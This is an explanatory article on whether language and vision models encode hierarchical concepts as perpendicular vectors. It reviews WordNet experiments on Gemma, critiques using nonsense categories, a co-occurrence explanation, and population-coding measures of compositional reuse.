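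The vector for "eagle" is the sum of three perpendicular parts: "animal", what distinguishes birds from other animals, and what distinguishes eagles from other birds. Specific concepts have longer vectors than general ones, and the cosine between a concept's vector and that of any of its ancestors equals the length of the ancestor's vector divided by the length of the concept's.

Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, with the vectors for the alternatives as its corners. Three alternatives form a triangle, which is perpendicular to the vector for "animal" by the second relation. In the example, dog, eagle and trout are the corners of a triangle in the plane where the first coordinate is 2.

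Any list of concepts has a polytope in this sense, even dog, sandwich and running. For natural categories, Park and colleagues prove the more specific result that if the model can give k alternatives any combination of probabilities, their vectors form a simplex, which has k corners and k − 1 dimensions. If three alternatives lay on a single line, moving along it could not make one more likely without changing the odds between the other two. In a triangle, moving towards a corner at right angles to the opposite side makes that alternative more likely and leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. The simplex prediction is easier to satisfy than the prediction of right angles, because a handful of vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost always form a simplex.

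### The test on WordNet

WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific. Park and colleagues treated each group as a concept that applies to every word in that group or any group below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the groups with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which left 593 groups of nouns and 364 of verbs. Gemma-2B is a language model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 dimensions.

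To estimate a concept's vector, they started from the average of its words' whitened vectors, E(g). They then used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction along which a group's members vary little but stand far from everything else:

direction = Cov(g)† E(g), scaled to length one

Here Cov(g) is the covariance of the group's words, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives less weight to directions in which those words differ. The vector's length is the average position of the group's words along this direction. Most groups have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so Park and colleagues used a "shrinkage" estimate of the covariance, which is more stable in small samples. When they used the simple average as the vector instead, the words' positions were more spread out.

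In 2,048 dimensions, a direction that fits any set of 50 words is easy to find, even if the words are unrelated. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each vector from 70 per cent of a group's words and checked it on the other 30 per cent. They scaled the results so that the theory predicts 1 for words with the concept and 0 for words without it. For most groups, the average was close to 1 for the unseen words and close to 0 for random words.

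As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which kept the vectors and the WordNet groups but removed any relation between them. The unseen words then scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the unembedding vectors reflect WordNet's categories, because a vector estimated from some animals also applied to animals not used to estimate it.

As the theory predicts, parent and child concepts also had similar vectors, and so did siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", which should both contain the vector for "animal". After shuffling, the vectors for siblings were nearly perpendicular. Those for parents and children were still similar, but only because the parent's words included the child's.

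Park and colleagues then measured the cosine between each parent and its child's variation. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, but far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random concept. The fourth relation, between successive variations, also held approximately. Results were similar for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. Without whitening, the right angles disappeared.

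When Park and colleagues used all the words, the cosine was close to 0 for the shuffled vectors too, so a right angle is weak evidence of meaning if the child's words are a subset of the parent's. They therefore repeated the measurement with a separate random 70 per cent of the words for each concept, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

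### What adding a parent vector changes

The definition concerns the effect of adding a concept to the context, so Park and colleagues also calculated that effect. They took the difference between two general concepts, such as "animal − plant", scaled it to length one and added it to the context vector. They compared how much this changed the log-odds between plant words and animal words with how much it changed the log-odds between words for two kinds of animal. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these changes over all pairs of words.

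| Contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Contrast under it | Change in that contrast's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 in log-odds multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average odds of a reptile against a mammal barely change, as the theory predicts, but a pair of words one standard deviation from the mean has its odds multiplied or divided by more than three. As a rough comparison, in whitened coordinates a random direction of length one would change the log-odds of two random tokens by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The vector for the parent contrast therefore changes the odds between individual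 mammal and reptile words almost as much as an arbitrary vector would.

These numbers are not an independent test of the model's behaviour. The change in log-odds is again v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), which doesn't include the context vector, so the change is the same for every context, as Park and colleagues point out. Anyone could calculate the table from the concept vectors and the unembedding vectors without prompting the model. The table restates the geometry as log-odds, using words that Park and colleagues had used to estimate the vectors.

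### Earlier layers and longer names

An intervention inside the network is less predictable, because later layers still process the altered state. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studied these internal states, so it could also include names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which have no unembedding vector of their own.

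To complete the prompt "Osaka is part of", a model has to turn its state at "Osaka" (the child) into a state from which it can produce "Japan" (the parent). Sakata and colleagues approximated this computation by a linear map, Ws + b, where s is the child's state. The matrix W describes how small changes in the child's state affect the parent's, averaged over many examples. An approximate inverse of the map turns the model's state for "Japan" into a direction that the states for places in Japan should share. Sakata and colleagues learned a separate map for each level of a hierarchy, since the step from a city to a country may differ from the step from a country to a region.

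They tested the method on hierarchies of locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms, and kept only the facts the model got right in a multiple-choice test. They learned each map from some branches of a hierarchy and tested it on others. For locations, they learned the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

To measure accuracy, they checked whether a child's state had its largest dot product with the direction for its correct parent. They also tried to change the model's answer. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the state at "Paris" in every layer, added the direction for Germany, and counted a success if "Germany" became more likely than "France". For comparison, they used directions from a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. It cannot handle parents it has not seen, so they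 trained it on some of the test examples, which gave it an advantage. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| Domain | Accuracy, linear maps | Accuracy, classifier | Changed answers, linear maps | Changed answers, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 55% | 67% | 58% |
| Research topics | 52% | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| People | 89% | 63% | 65% | 32% |
| Organisations | 93% | 72% | 57% | 35% |
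| Organisms | 72% | 55% | 57% | 28% |

A third method used the average state of each parent's children as its direction. It was only 29 to 47 per cent accurate and rarely changed answers outside the location domain.

Sakata and colleagues also compared two Llama models and two Qwen models on facts that all four knew. The models' states identified an organism's parent 53 to 98 per cent of the time, while adding and subtracting the corresponding directions changed the models' answers 12 to 75 per cent of the time. For the largest model, Qwen3 14B, these rates were 80 and 12 per cent. The rest of the network therefore does not always respond to a direction that reveals a general concept, at least in the way this intervention requires.

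Some of the errors involve only one level. For "Leping", a city in China, the method chose the wrong country, India, but the correct region, Eastern Asia. It correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans but placed cetaceans among the fish. Each level has its own map and directions, so the answers at different levels can be inconsistent.

The hierarchical information occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 in the models' states. These dimensions tended to differ between domains, although the arrangement of concepts within them was similar. In this sense, the models reuse parts mostly within a domain. For example, the representations of Japanese cities share parts with each other but few with those of baseball players.

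The experiments support the idea that a general concept has a direction its children share, and that this direction can affect what the model writes. They provide less evidence that a child's variation is at right angles to its parent's vector, because Sakata and colleagues did not compare the two, and their criterion for a changed answer ignores side effects on other concepts, which are central to Park and colleagues' definition.

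A concept also has no single vector inside the network, because internal states, unlike unembedding vectors, depend on the preceding words. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to aspects of the word such as its category or sensory properties. In 23 models, changing the prompt moved different words in different directions, and the direction that explained the most variance accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of it. The directions varied more for abstract words than for concrete ones. Two average vectors could therefore be at right angles even if the corresponding vectors in many particular contexts are not.

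### Angles in 44 models

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive measurements of these angles, using 25 vision transformers and 19 language models, in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. The vision models were trained in six ways, including from labels, from captions (CLIP) and from images alone (DINO). The concepts were classes in ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled photographs, that also appear in the vocabulary CommonWords79k. They represented each concept by the average vector of its members, whitened each model's vectors separately and took the hierarchy from WordNet.

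They report average cosines for three pairs of vectors and compare them with the results when an unrelated concept replaces the parent as the reference.

| Cosine between | Parent as reference | Unrelated concept as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Child and reference | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Child − reference, and reference | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| Child − reference, and sibling − reference | −0.30 | 0.73 |

The first column fits a code in which the child's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular variation. The second column is close to what we would expect for unrelated concepts with vectors of equal length. If two such vectors are perpendicular, their difference is at 135 degrees to the one subtracted, which gives a cosine of −0.71.

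We can estimate the size of the variation from these averages. If the variation is perpendicular to the parent, the cosine between child and parent is the parent's length divided by the child's. A cosine of 0.72 makes the child 1/0.72 = 1.39 times as long as the parent. By Pythagoras' theorem, the variation is then √(1.39² − 1) = 0.96 times as long as the parent, so the part of a typical child that distinguishes it from its siblings is about as large as the part that comes from its parent.

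The same averages imply a cosine of about 0.37 between siblings. The shared parent contributes 0.72² = 0.52. The variations account for the remaining 0.48 of each child's squared length and have a cosine of −0.30 with each other, so they contribute −0.30 × 0.48 = −0.14. Shang and colleagues plot the similarity between siblings for each layer and describe it as positive but smaller than the similarity between parent and child, as it is in this estimate.

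The comparison with unrelated concepts provides another rough check. If the vectors for the child, the sibling and the unrelated concept have the same length, and the unrelated one is perpendicular to the other two, the bottom-right entry should equal (1 + s)/2, where s is the cosine between siblings. An entry of 0.73 gives s = 0.46. The two estimates need not match exactly, because both treat averages over many pairs as if they described one typical family, and real concept vectors differ in length.

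The negative cosine between siblings' variations is expected if a parent lies near the centre of its children. When k variations have equal lengths and sum to zero, the average cosine between them must be −1/(k − 1). This is −0.50 for the dog, eagle and trout in the example, −0.33 for four children and −0.25 for five. The measured −0.30 lies between the values for four and five children.

Shang and colleagues found the same pattern at every layer. They also plotted individual parent-child pairs for two vision models and two language models. In all four, the cosine between the variation and the parent was spread symmetrically around zero, slightly more widely in the language models. The variation is therefore at a right angle to the parent on average, but the angle for individual pairs can be larger or smaller than 90 degrees.

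These results extend beyond the final layer, but they depend on a different choice of coordinates. Park and colleagues' argument uses the formula for the output probabilities to connect the unembedding vectors to the context vectors. They note that their whitening technique applies only to the final layer, and that how to measure angles in earlier layers is an open question. Shang and colleagues whiten each model's own representations, which they describe as a simple approximation to a causal inner product. The right angles they find are consistent with Park and colleagues' theory, but the theory does not predict them inside a language model or in a vision model that has no vocabulary.

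Shang and colleagues also tested whether different models arrange the same concepts in the same way. For each pair of models, they used one set of concepts to find the rotation or reflection that best aligned the two models' spaces. They then checked whether the vectors between other concepts, such as the one from "cat" to "dog", pointed the same way in both models. The average cosine was 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models and 0.49 between a language model and a vision model.

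The positions of the concepts themselves agreed less, with averages of 0.36, 0.41 and 0.25. Some of this gap is due to the method, because Shang and colleagues added each model's overall mean back before comparing positions. Adding the mean can reduce the agreement between positions, but it doesn't affect the difference between two concepts in the same model.

In a simulation, Shang and colleagues linked this agreement to the right angles. They placed 84 concepts in a three-level hierarchy in two artificial spaces and built individual examples as weighted sums of concepts. The differences between examples agreed best across the two spaces when each child concept's variation was perpendicular to its parent, and agreed less as the angle moved away from 90 degrees. The result depends on the simulation's assumption that examples are sums of concepts.

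The models may also agree partly because they learned from similar data. Most of the language models trained on overlapping collections of web pages and books, and the vision models that learned from captions also had overlapping sources. Captions can't be the whole explanation, though. When Shang and colleagues compared individual images with their captions, DINO, which learned without text, agreed with Llama 3 8B about as well as CLIP did (0.306 against 0.311). Untrained networks scored close to zero in the same kind of test, so the agreement comes from training rather than the networks' design.

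## Does a right angle between parent and child show that a model uses the hierarchy?

In language and vision models, the variation that distinguishes a child concept is at right angles to its parent's vector, at least on average. This is evidence of a hierarchy in the model only if the same measurement gives a different result for concepts with no hierarchy. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critique of Park and colleagues, argues that the result is the same. The critics ran Park and colleagues' code on Gemma's vectors for two word lists they generated with ChatGPT.

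One list sorted emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other had five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred unrelated words each. One category began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The critics found right angles in both lists, and the nonsense categories formed a simplex as the animal categories had. Random, untrained unembedding vectors gave the same results. The critics concluded that the geometry is a trivial result of whitening and the large number of dimensions.

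The emotion list is the weaker example because Park and colleagues' theory doesn't predict that opposite emotions have opposite vectors. The critics expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, because the words have opposite meanings, but found them nearly perpendicular. Under the theory, each vector should contain the vector for "emotion", since joy and sadness are both emotions, and this would make the two more similar. If anything, a right angle suggests that they share less than the theory predicts.

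The difference between two opposites' vectors can steer a model both ways even if the vectors are perpendicular, though the critics also object that this would be impossible. If joy is (1, 0) and sadness is (0, 1), adding (1, −1) to the context raises the log-odds of a joyful word against a sad one by 2, and subtracting it lowers them by 2.

The nonsense categories are a more serious problem, because no theory of meaning predicts a hierarchy that includes toasters and penguins but not kettles and puffins.

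### An invented hierarchy of six words

The critics explain the right angle partly by the fact that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions.

High dimension alone can't explain the right angle between a parent and its child's variation. If the "parent" and "child" are unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the variation (child minus parent) and the parent is −0.71, which is an angle of 135 degrees.

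The nested sets of words matter more. Take a vocabulary of six words, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Declare that a, b and c belong to an invented category, and that a is the only member of one of its subcategories. Under Park and colleagues' definition, all members of a category must have the same dot product with its unit vector, and this dot product sets the length of the category's vector. The unit vector here is (a + b + c)/√3. Each member has a dot product of 1/√3 with it, so the parent's vector is

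p = (a + b + c)/3

which is simply the average of its members. The child's vector is a. Then

a · p = 1/3 and p · p = 1/3, so (a − p) · p = 0

The variation is exactly perpendicular to the parent, although the category means nothing. The same is true of any nested categories in this vocabulary. If the parent has n words and the child has some of them, the parent's dot products with the child and with itself both equal 1/n, so its dot product with their difference is zero. (The unscaled sum a + b + c would not work as the parent, because its dot product with the variation is 1 − 3 = −2.)

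The table compares the two explanations for all four of the right angles that Park and colleagues derive.

| Pair of vectors | Cosine for unrelated, perpendicular concepts of equal length | Cosine for an invented hierarchy of perpendicular words |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, and child − parent | −0.71 | 0 |
| Parent, and difference between two children | 0 | 0 |
| Difference between two general concepts, and difference between two children of one of them | 0 | 0 |
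| Child − parent, and grandchild − child | −0.50 | 0 |

High dimension is enough to produce the two middle rows. The other two also require the child's words to be among the parent's.

The invented category also satisfies Park and colleagues' definition of a represented concept. Adding p to the context raises the scores of a, b and c by 1/3 each and leaves those of d, e and f unchanged, so the category becomes more likely while the odds among its members stay the same. A vector can therefore have the required effect on the output probabilities even if the network never groups the words together.

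Whitening helps bring real vocabularies closer to this example. If a vocabulary has no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening can make the word vectors perpendicular whatever the network learned. Gemma has about 125 tokens for every dimension, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But if they have similar lengths, whitening still fixes the typical size of the cosine between two of them at about 0.022. This is why random vectors pass the test for right angles. Whitening does not fix the cosine for any particular pair, so the cosine between related words can still be much larger.

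### How much overlap separate samples remove

Park and colleagues tried to remove the effect of nested word sets by independently sampling 70 per cent of each concept's words. This moved the cosine for shuffled vectors from near 0 to about −0.2.

Independent samples remove only part of the overlap. Each word in the child's sample still has a 70 per cent chance of being in the parent's. For perpendicular words and plain averages, the expected result is approximately

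cosine = −(1 − s) / √(1/r + 1 − 2s)

where s is the share of words in each sample and r is the number of words in the child divided by the number in the parent.

| Share of words sampled | Child has 20% of the parent's words | Child has 40% | Child has 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.45 |
| No words in common | −0.41 | −0.53 | −0.67 |

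Even without any hierarchy, the remaining overlap would therefore produce roughly the −0.2 found for the shuffled vectors. If the samples had shared no words, the angles for meaningless categories would have been much further from a right angle.

The comparison still favours Park and colleagues. Both sets of vectors had the same overlap, but only the real ones gave cosines near 0, so the real vectors for words in a category must share something beyond the words the samples have in common. A stricter test would estimate every parent from one half of the vocabulary and every child from the other, and check whether the real vectors still give a cosine near 0.

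### When the parent is an average

A second route to the same numbers doesn't depend on perpendicular words. If a parent's vector p is a weighted average of its children's vectors cᵢ, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1, then

Σ wᵢ(cᵢ − p) = p − p = 0

The weighted average of the variations is 0, so the weighted average of their dot products with the parent, or with any other vector, is also 0. This holds for any vectors, including ones a network learned for reasons unrelated to the hierarchy.

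For example, suppose that a parent has two children, at (3, 0) and (1, 0). Their average is (2, 0), and the variations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The cosines with the parent are 1 and −1, which average to 0 even though both variations lie along the same line as the parent. Adding the parent's vector would also favour one child over the other, which Park and colleagues' definition forbids. An average cosine of 0 therefore doesn't show that the variations are perpendicular to the parent. The individual cosines need to be close to 0, and high dimension can keep them close, because a variation in an arbitrary direction will have only a small component along the parent.

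Cancellation also makes siblings oppose each other, with an average cosine of −1/(k − 1) between k variations of equal length.

How far this applies to the published measurements depends on how each study computed its parents. Shang and colleagues use plain averages. The identity is exact if the parent includes all of its children's members and each member belongs to exactly one child. If the parent class has its own photographs, the identity is only approximate. Even then, photographs labelled "mammal" presumably show a mixture of mammals, so their average should lie near the centre of the children.

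Two numbers are enough to reproduce the averages that Shang and colleagues report. If a typical parent is the average of 4.3 equally long children, with a cosine of 0.37 between siblings, then the cosine between child and parent is 0.72, the average cosine between the variation and the parent is 0, and the average cosine between siblings' variations is −0.30. If the siblings were unrelated, the last two figures would stay the same, but the cosine between child and parent would fall to 0.48. The similarity between siblings is the informative part of the result because averaging does not guarantee it.

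Park and colleagues' estimate equals the plain average if a parent's words vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, the identity holds only approximately. Sakata and colleagues avoid the problem by using linear maps to derive a parent's direction from the model's state for the parent's own name. But they did not measure the angle between a parent and its children's variations.

### What the controls rule out

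Park and colleagues found that the cosine in Gemma moves far from 0 when a random concept replaces the parent. This is the simplest reply to the critics, because it shows that high dimension alone does not produce the right angle.

Replacing the parent with a random concept does not rule out nested word sets as the cause of the right angle, because a random concept also shares few or no words with the child. In the six-word vocabulary, replacing the parent of a with (d + e + f)/3 changes the cosine from 0 to −0.5, so a meaningless hierarchy also passes this control.

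It is more informative to test a category's vector on words that weren't used to estimate it. If the invented category's vector comes only from a and b, it is (a + b)/2, and its dot product with c is 0, so it doesn't distinguish c, which belongs to the category, from d, which doesn't. In Gemma, by contrast, the vectors for most WordNet groups separated unseen members from random words, but not after Park and colleagues shuffled which vector went with which word. Neither nested sets nor whitening can explain this difference.

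However, Park and colleagues' split may make the test easier to pass than it looks. Each group included several forms of the same word, so a random split can put "dog" in the part used for the estimate and "Dogs" in the part used for the test. A network could give these tokens similar vectors without grouping dogs with other animals. Shuffling doesn't expose this because it also removes the similarity between forms of the same word. Keeping all forms of a word in the same part would solve the problem.

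Neither the critique nor the replies compare WordNet categories with invented ones on all the measures at once. The fairest control for a WordNet category would be an invented category with the same number of words, the same subcategories and the same mixture of word forms. If both had right angles, but only the WordNet category had a shared direction that also identified its unseen members, the right angles would come from the method and the shared direction would come from training.

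### A hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Even when training produces a hierarchy, the network's use of it may not be the reason it exists. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that the hierarchy results from which words appear near each other. Korchinski and colleagues applied this approach to analogies such as "king" and "queen", and Nava and Wyart extend it to hierarchies.

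Let R be the number of times more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. Nava and Wyart use the measure

M = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1)

which is 0 at chance level and can't exceed 2. They make two assumptions. The first is that M depends only on the distance between two words in the WordNet hierarchy, apart from noise. "Bird" is one step from "animal" and two steps from "fish", for example. The second is that M is positive and falls as the distance grows.

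They checked both in English Wikipedia, counting word pairs up to 16 positions apart and giving nearer pairs more weight. The average of M fell roughly exponentially with distance d, and they fitted it with 1.967e^(−1.235d).

| Steps apart | Example | M on the fitted curve | Corresponding R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.57 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.05 | 1.05 |
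| 4 | bird, tree | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The examples only illustrate the distances, since individual pairs can lie far from the curve. The decline also appeared among pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth, so it doesn't arise merely because nearby words tend to share a more specific category.

Word2vec, a simple method for representing words as vectors, learns vectors whose dot products approximate M. If M depends only on distance in a symmetrical tree, the tree determines the main directions in which the vectors vary. Nava and Wyart find these directions from the eigenvectors of the table of M for all pairs of words. Each eigenvector gives every word a positive or negative coordinate, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along that direction.

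They prove that in a tree where every concept above the bottom level has two children, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign for every word and varies only with a word's level. The leading eigenvectors that separate branches then go from coarse splits to fine ones. The four largest eigenvalues for seven words and the fitted curve are as follows.

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector separates |
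|---|---|
| 3.47 | Nothing: every word has the same sign |
| 2.71 | Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish |
| 1.80 | Flower from tree |
| 1.80 | Bird from fish |

"Organism", at the top of the tree, has a coordinate of 0 in the last three. The other three eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, and their eigenvectors mainly contrast one level of the tree with another.

The proof relies on symmetry. Exchanging the plant and animal branches leaves every distance in the tree unchanged, so the contrasts between the two branches form a separate block of the table. A larger branch's block contains a smaller branch's block in one corner. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric table is at least as large as that of such a corner block, so the leading contrast within a larger branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast within a smaller one. WordNet is irregular,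 so the exact theorem applies only to regular trees within it.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each top concept. They compared the main directions predicted by the fitted curve with those in word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Their score is 1 if the top k directions span the same space in both, and averages k/15 for a random space. Both kinds of vectors matched the theory much better than they did when shuffled among the words. They also matched better than when the same 15 vectors were rearranged within the tree, so the match depends on each word's position in the hierarchy.

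This test has an advantage over checking for a right angle because each concept in the tree is a single word with its own vector. "Animal" is therefore not an average of "bird" and "fish", and no concept's set of words contains another's. Nava and Wyart also kept only one form of each word, which avoids the problem with "dog" and "Dogs".

They then applied Park and colleagues' estimate to artificial vectors built from the fitted curve alone. Using an independent 70 per cent sample for each concept, they again found cosines close to 0 between parents and their children's variations, and cosines far from 0 when they shuffled the parents. The artificial vectors also separated unseen members of a category from random words, although with more spread than Gemma's vectors.

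The angle depends strongly on how the parent's vector is defined, as a calculation with three words shows. On the fitted curve, a word's dot product is 1.97 with itself, 0.57 with its parent and 0.17 with its sibling. If the vector for the word "animal" represents the parent, the cosine between "bird − animal" and "animal" is −0.60, an angle of 127 degrees. If the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish" represents the parent instead, the cosine between "bird" minus this average and the average itself is −0.04, an angle of 93 degrees. The second result fits Nava and Wyart's observation that their theory gives only approximate right angles, even without noise.

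Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". The results support this for word vectors, because word2vec learns only from pairs of nearby words and has no later layers that could use a category. Finding the same geometry in Gemma therefore doesn't by itself show that Gemma uses it.

Nava and Wyart go further when they say that function doesn't drive the organisation. The artificial vectors show that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the pattern, but the pattern in Gemma could have another cause. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that they have no theory of how a transformer learns it. The match was also much weaker for the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model than for Gemma's unembedding vectors. They gave these models each concept's name without any surrounding text, so the layers may organise concepts differently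 in a sentence. A network can also use a structure regardless of how it arose. A model that learned from co-occurrence that dogs resemble other animals could still rely on the resemblance to answer questions about dogs.

### Effects inside the network

Showing that a model uses the hierarchy requires changing the network's internal state and observing the effect on later layers. Park and colleagues' intervention on the final context vector can't show this, because the unembedding vectors alone determine the result. Sakata and colleagues come closer. Their interventions, such as replacing the direction for France with the one for Germany in the states at "Paris", often changed the model's answer.

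Their experiment does not establish that the network builds a child from a reusable parent and a separate variation. If the network did this, replacing the "animal" part of the state for "dog" with the corresponding part for "plant" should change answers that depend on being an animal, such as whether a dog breathes through lungs. The same replacement should work for eagles and trout, allowing for facts that differ among animals, even if neither was used to estimate the direction. Strengthening the "animal" part should leave the odds of "dog" against "eagle" roughly unchanged.

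Such an experiment would need controls, because any large enough change to a network's state can alter its answers. Researchers could measure how much disruption to expect by using vectors of the same length from invented categories. If a WordNet category had no more effect than these, the result would not be evidence that the network uses it, even if the category's variations were exactly perpendicular to it. A much larger and more selective effect would be evidence of use, even if the angles were only roughly 90 degrees.

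## How can a population of neurons show whether attributes are reused or arbitrarily mixed?

Researchers can look for reuse by comparing a whole population's responses across combinations of attributes, because whether a network reuses an attribute depends on how its responses to different inputs are related. Four objects are enough to show the method. In the conjunction code below, each object has its own neuron, while in the compositional code the four neurons stand for red, blue, circle and square.

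| Object | Conjunction code | Compositional code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

As with the sixteen coloured shapes, a linear probe for "red" trained on all the objects succeeds with both codes. If the probe is trained only on circles, the neurons for squares in the conjunction code are silent during training and get no weight. The probe then outputs 0 for both the red and the blue square, so it can only guess. In the compositional code, the same training gives the red neuron a positive weight and the blue neuron a negative one, and these weights also classify both squares correctly.

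The probe carries over when a change of colour moves the response in the same direction whatever the shape. In the compositional code, red minus blue is (1, −1, 0, 0) for circles and for squares, so the cosine between the two differences is 1. In the conjunction code, the difference is (1, 0, −1, 0) for circles and (0, 1, 0, −1) for squares, and the cosine is 0. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the interaction term:

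red circle − red square − blue circle + blue square

It has length 0 in the compositional code and length 2 in the conjunction code.

The conjunction code is more flexible. The four objects can be split into two pairs in three ways: by colour, by shape, or by the exclusive-or (XOR) of colour and shape, which puts the red circle and blue square on one side and the red square and blue circle on the other. A linear readout can make all three splits in the conjunction code, but only the splits by colour and shape in the compositional code. It cannot make the XOR split there for the same reason that it could not select some odd sets among the sixteen coloured shapes.

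### Measures for larger sets of objects

The same comparisons work for more colours, more shapes and further attributes, but each needs a null, the result to expect from a population without the property in question. The additive model writes the response to an object with colour a and shape b as

r(a, b) = m + u(a) + v(b) + e(a, b)

Here m is the average response to all the objects, u(a) is the colour's contribution, v(b) is the shape's, and e(a, b) is the interaction left over. If every combination occurs equally often, the best estimate of u(red) is the average response to red objects minus m. u and v together explain a share R² of the variance in response across objects.

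A high R² can be misleading. It is 1 for the compositional code but still 2/3 for the conjunction code, which reuses nothing, because the conjunction code's variance divides equally among colour, shape and interaction, and the model captures the first two. For n colours and n shapes with unrelated responses, R² is about 2/(n + 1), which is 0.40 for sixteen objects and 0.18 for a hundred. An R² of 0.8 is therefore much stronger evidence with ten colours and ten shapes than with two of each. Noise can also make an exactly additive code look non-additive, because averages over a limited number of trials will show some interaction. To conclude that a code is not additive, researchers have to compare it with a simulated additive code that is equally noisy.

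The held-out combination test generalises the probe trained on circles. A linear classifier learns an attribute from some combinations and is tested on the others. Its score is its accuracy on those others, averaged over the possible choices of training set. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues call this score cross-condition generalisation performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020). They call an attribute "abstract" if its score is significantly higher than for a random arrangement of the same conditions.

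Their null model moves the average response for each condition to a random position, while preserving the total variance between conditions and much of the structure of the noise around each average. The conditions stay distinct, so the null model includes cases where unrelated differences happen to point in similar directions. Shuffling the labels of individual trials would be simpler, but it would remove the differences between conditions along with any reuse.

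The parallelism score measures how consistently an attribute shifts the population response in the same direction, without training a classifier. With eight conditions and an attribute that divides them four against four, the researcher pairs each condition on one side with one on the other and takes the difference between their population responses. The score is the average cosine between these four differences, using whichever of the 24 possible pairings gives the highest average. Searching for the best pairing raises the score even for unrelated responses, so Bernardi and colleagues build the null distribution by repeating the whole calculation, including the search, on shuffled data.

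A classifier can score poorly on held-out combinations even when the differences are parallel, because noise can tilt it away from the line between two averages, and the held-out conditions may be much closer together than the training ones.

The number of ways a linear readout can split the conditions into two groups measures the flexibility of a population's code. Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and Bernardi and colleagues average the accuracy of a linear classifier over all of them. If three yes-or-no attributes combine additively, the eight responses form the corners of a box, and a linear readout can make only 7 of the 35 splits without error. Three of these divide the conditions by a single attribute, and the other four each group a corner with its three neighbours. The appropriate null model is a noisy box with sides adjusted to reproduce the measured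 scores on held-out combinations. If a linear readout can make more splits from the real population than from this null model, the population's code has interactions that the additive model leaves out.

Such interactions are compatible with reuse. Suppose we add a fifth neuron to the compositional code that outputs 0.5 for the red circle and the blue square and 0 for the other two objects. A linear readout can now make all three splits. But the cosine between the colour differences is still high, at 0.78, the additive model explains 94 per cent of the variance, and a colour probe trained on circles still classifies both squares correctly.

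### Scores below chance

A score far below 50 per cent on held-out combinations also indicates structure. Suppose a probe for XOR trains on the two red objects in the compositional code. It learns to separate circles from squares, which gives the wrong XOR label for both blue objects, so its accuracy on them is 0 per cent and the parallelism score is −1.

Real neurons can produce similar reversals. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes neurons that carry information about the on-screen positions of a player and two prey, only one of which the player has chosen to chase. A classifier trained to tell left from right using activity related to the player's own position scored 0.73 for the chosen prey and 0.32 for the unchosen prey. Both scores differed from those for shuffled labels (p < 0.001), and the paper interprets the lower score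 as an inverted axis.

An inverted axis is a weaker form of reuse, because a later neuron with fixed weights would tend to confuse left and right when reading the unchosen prey's position. Shuffling the labels is also a lenient test here. It shows that the scores would be unlikely if activity were unrelated to position, but not how often two unrelated arrangements would align or oppose each other this strongly.

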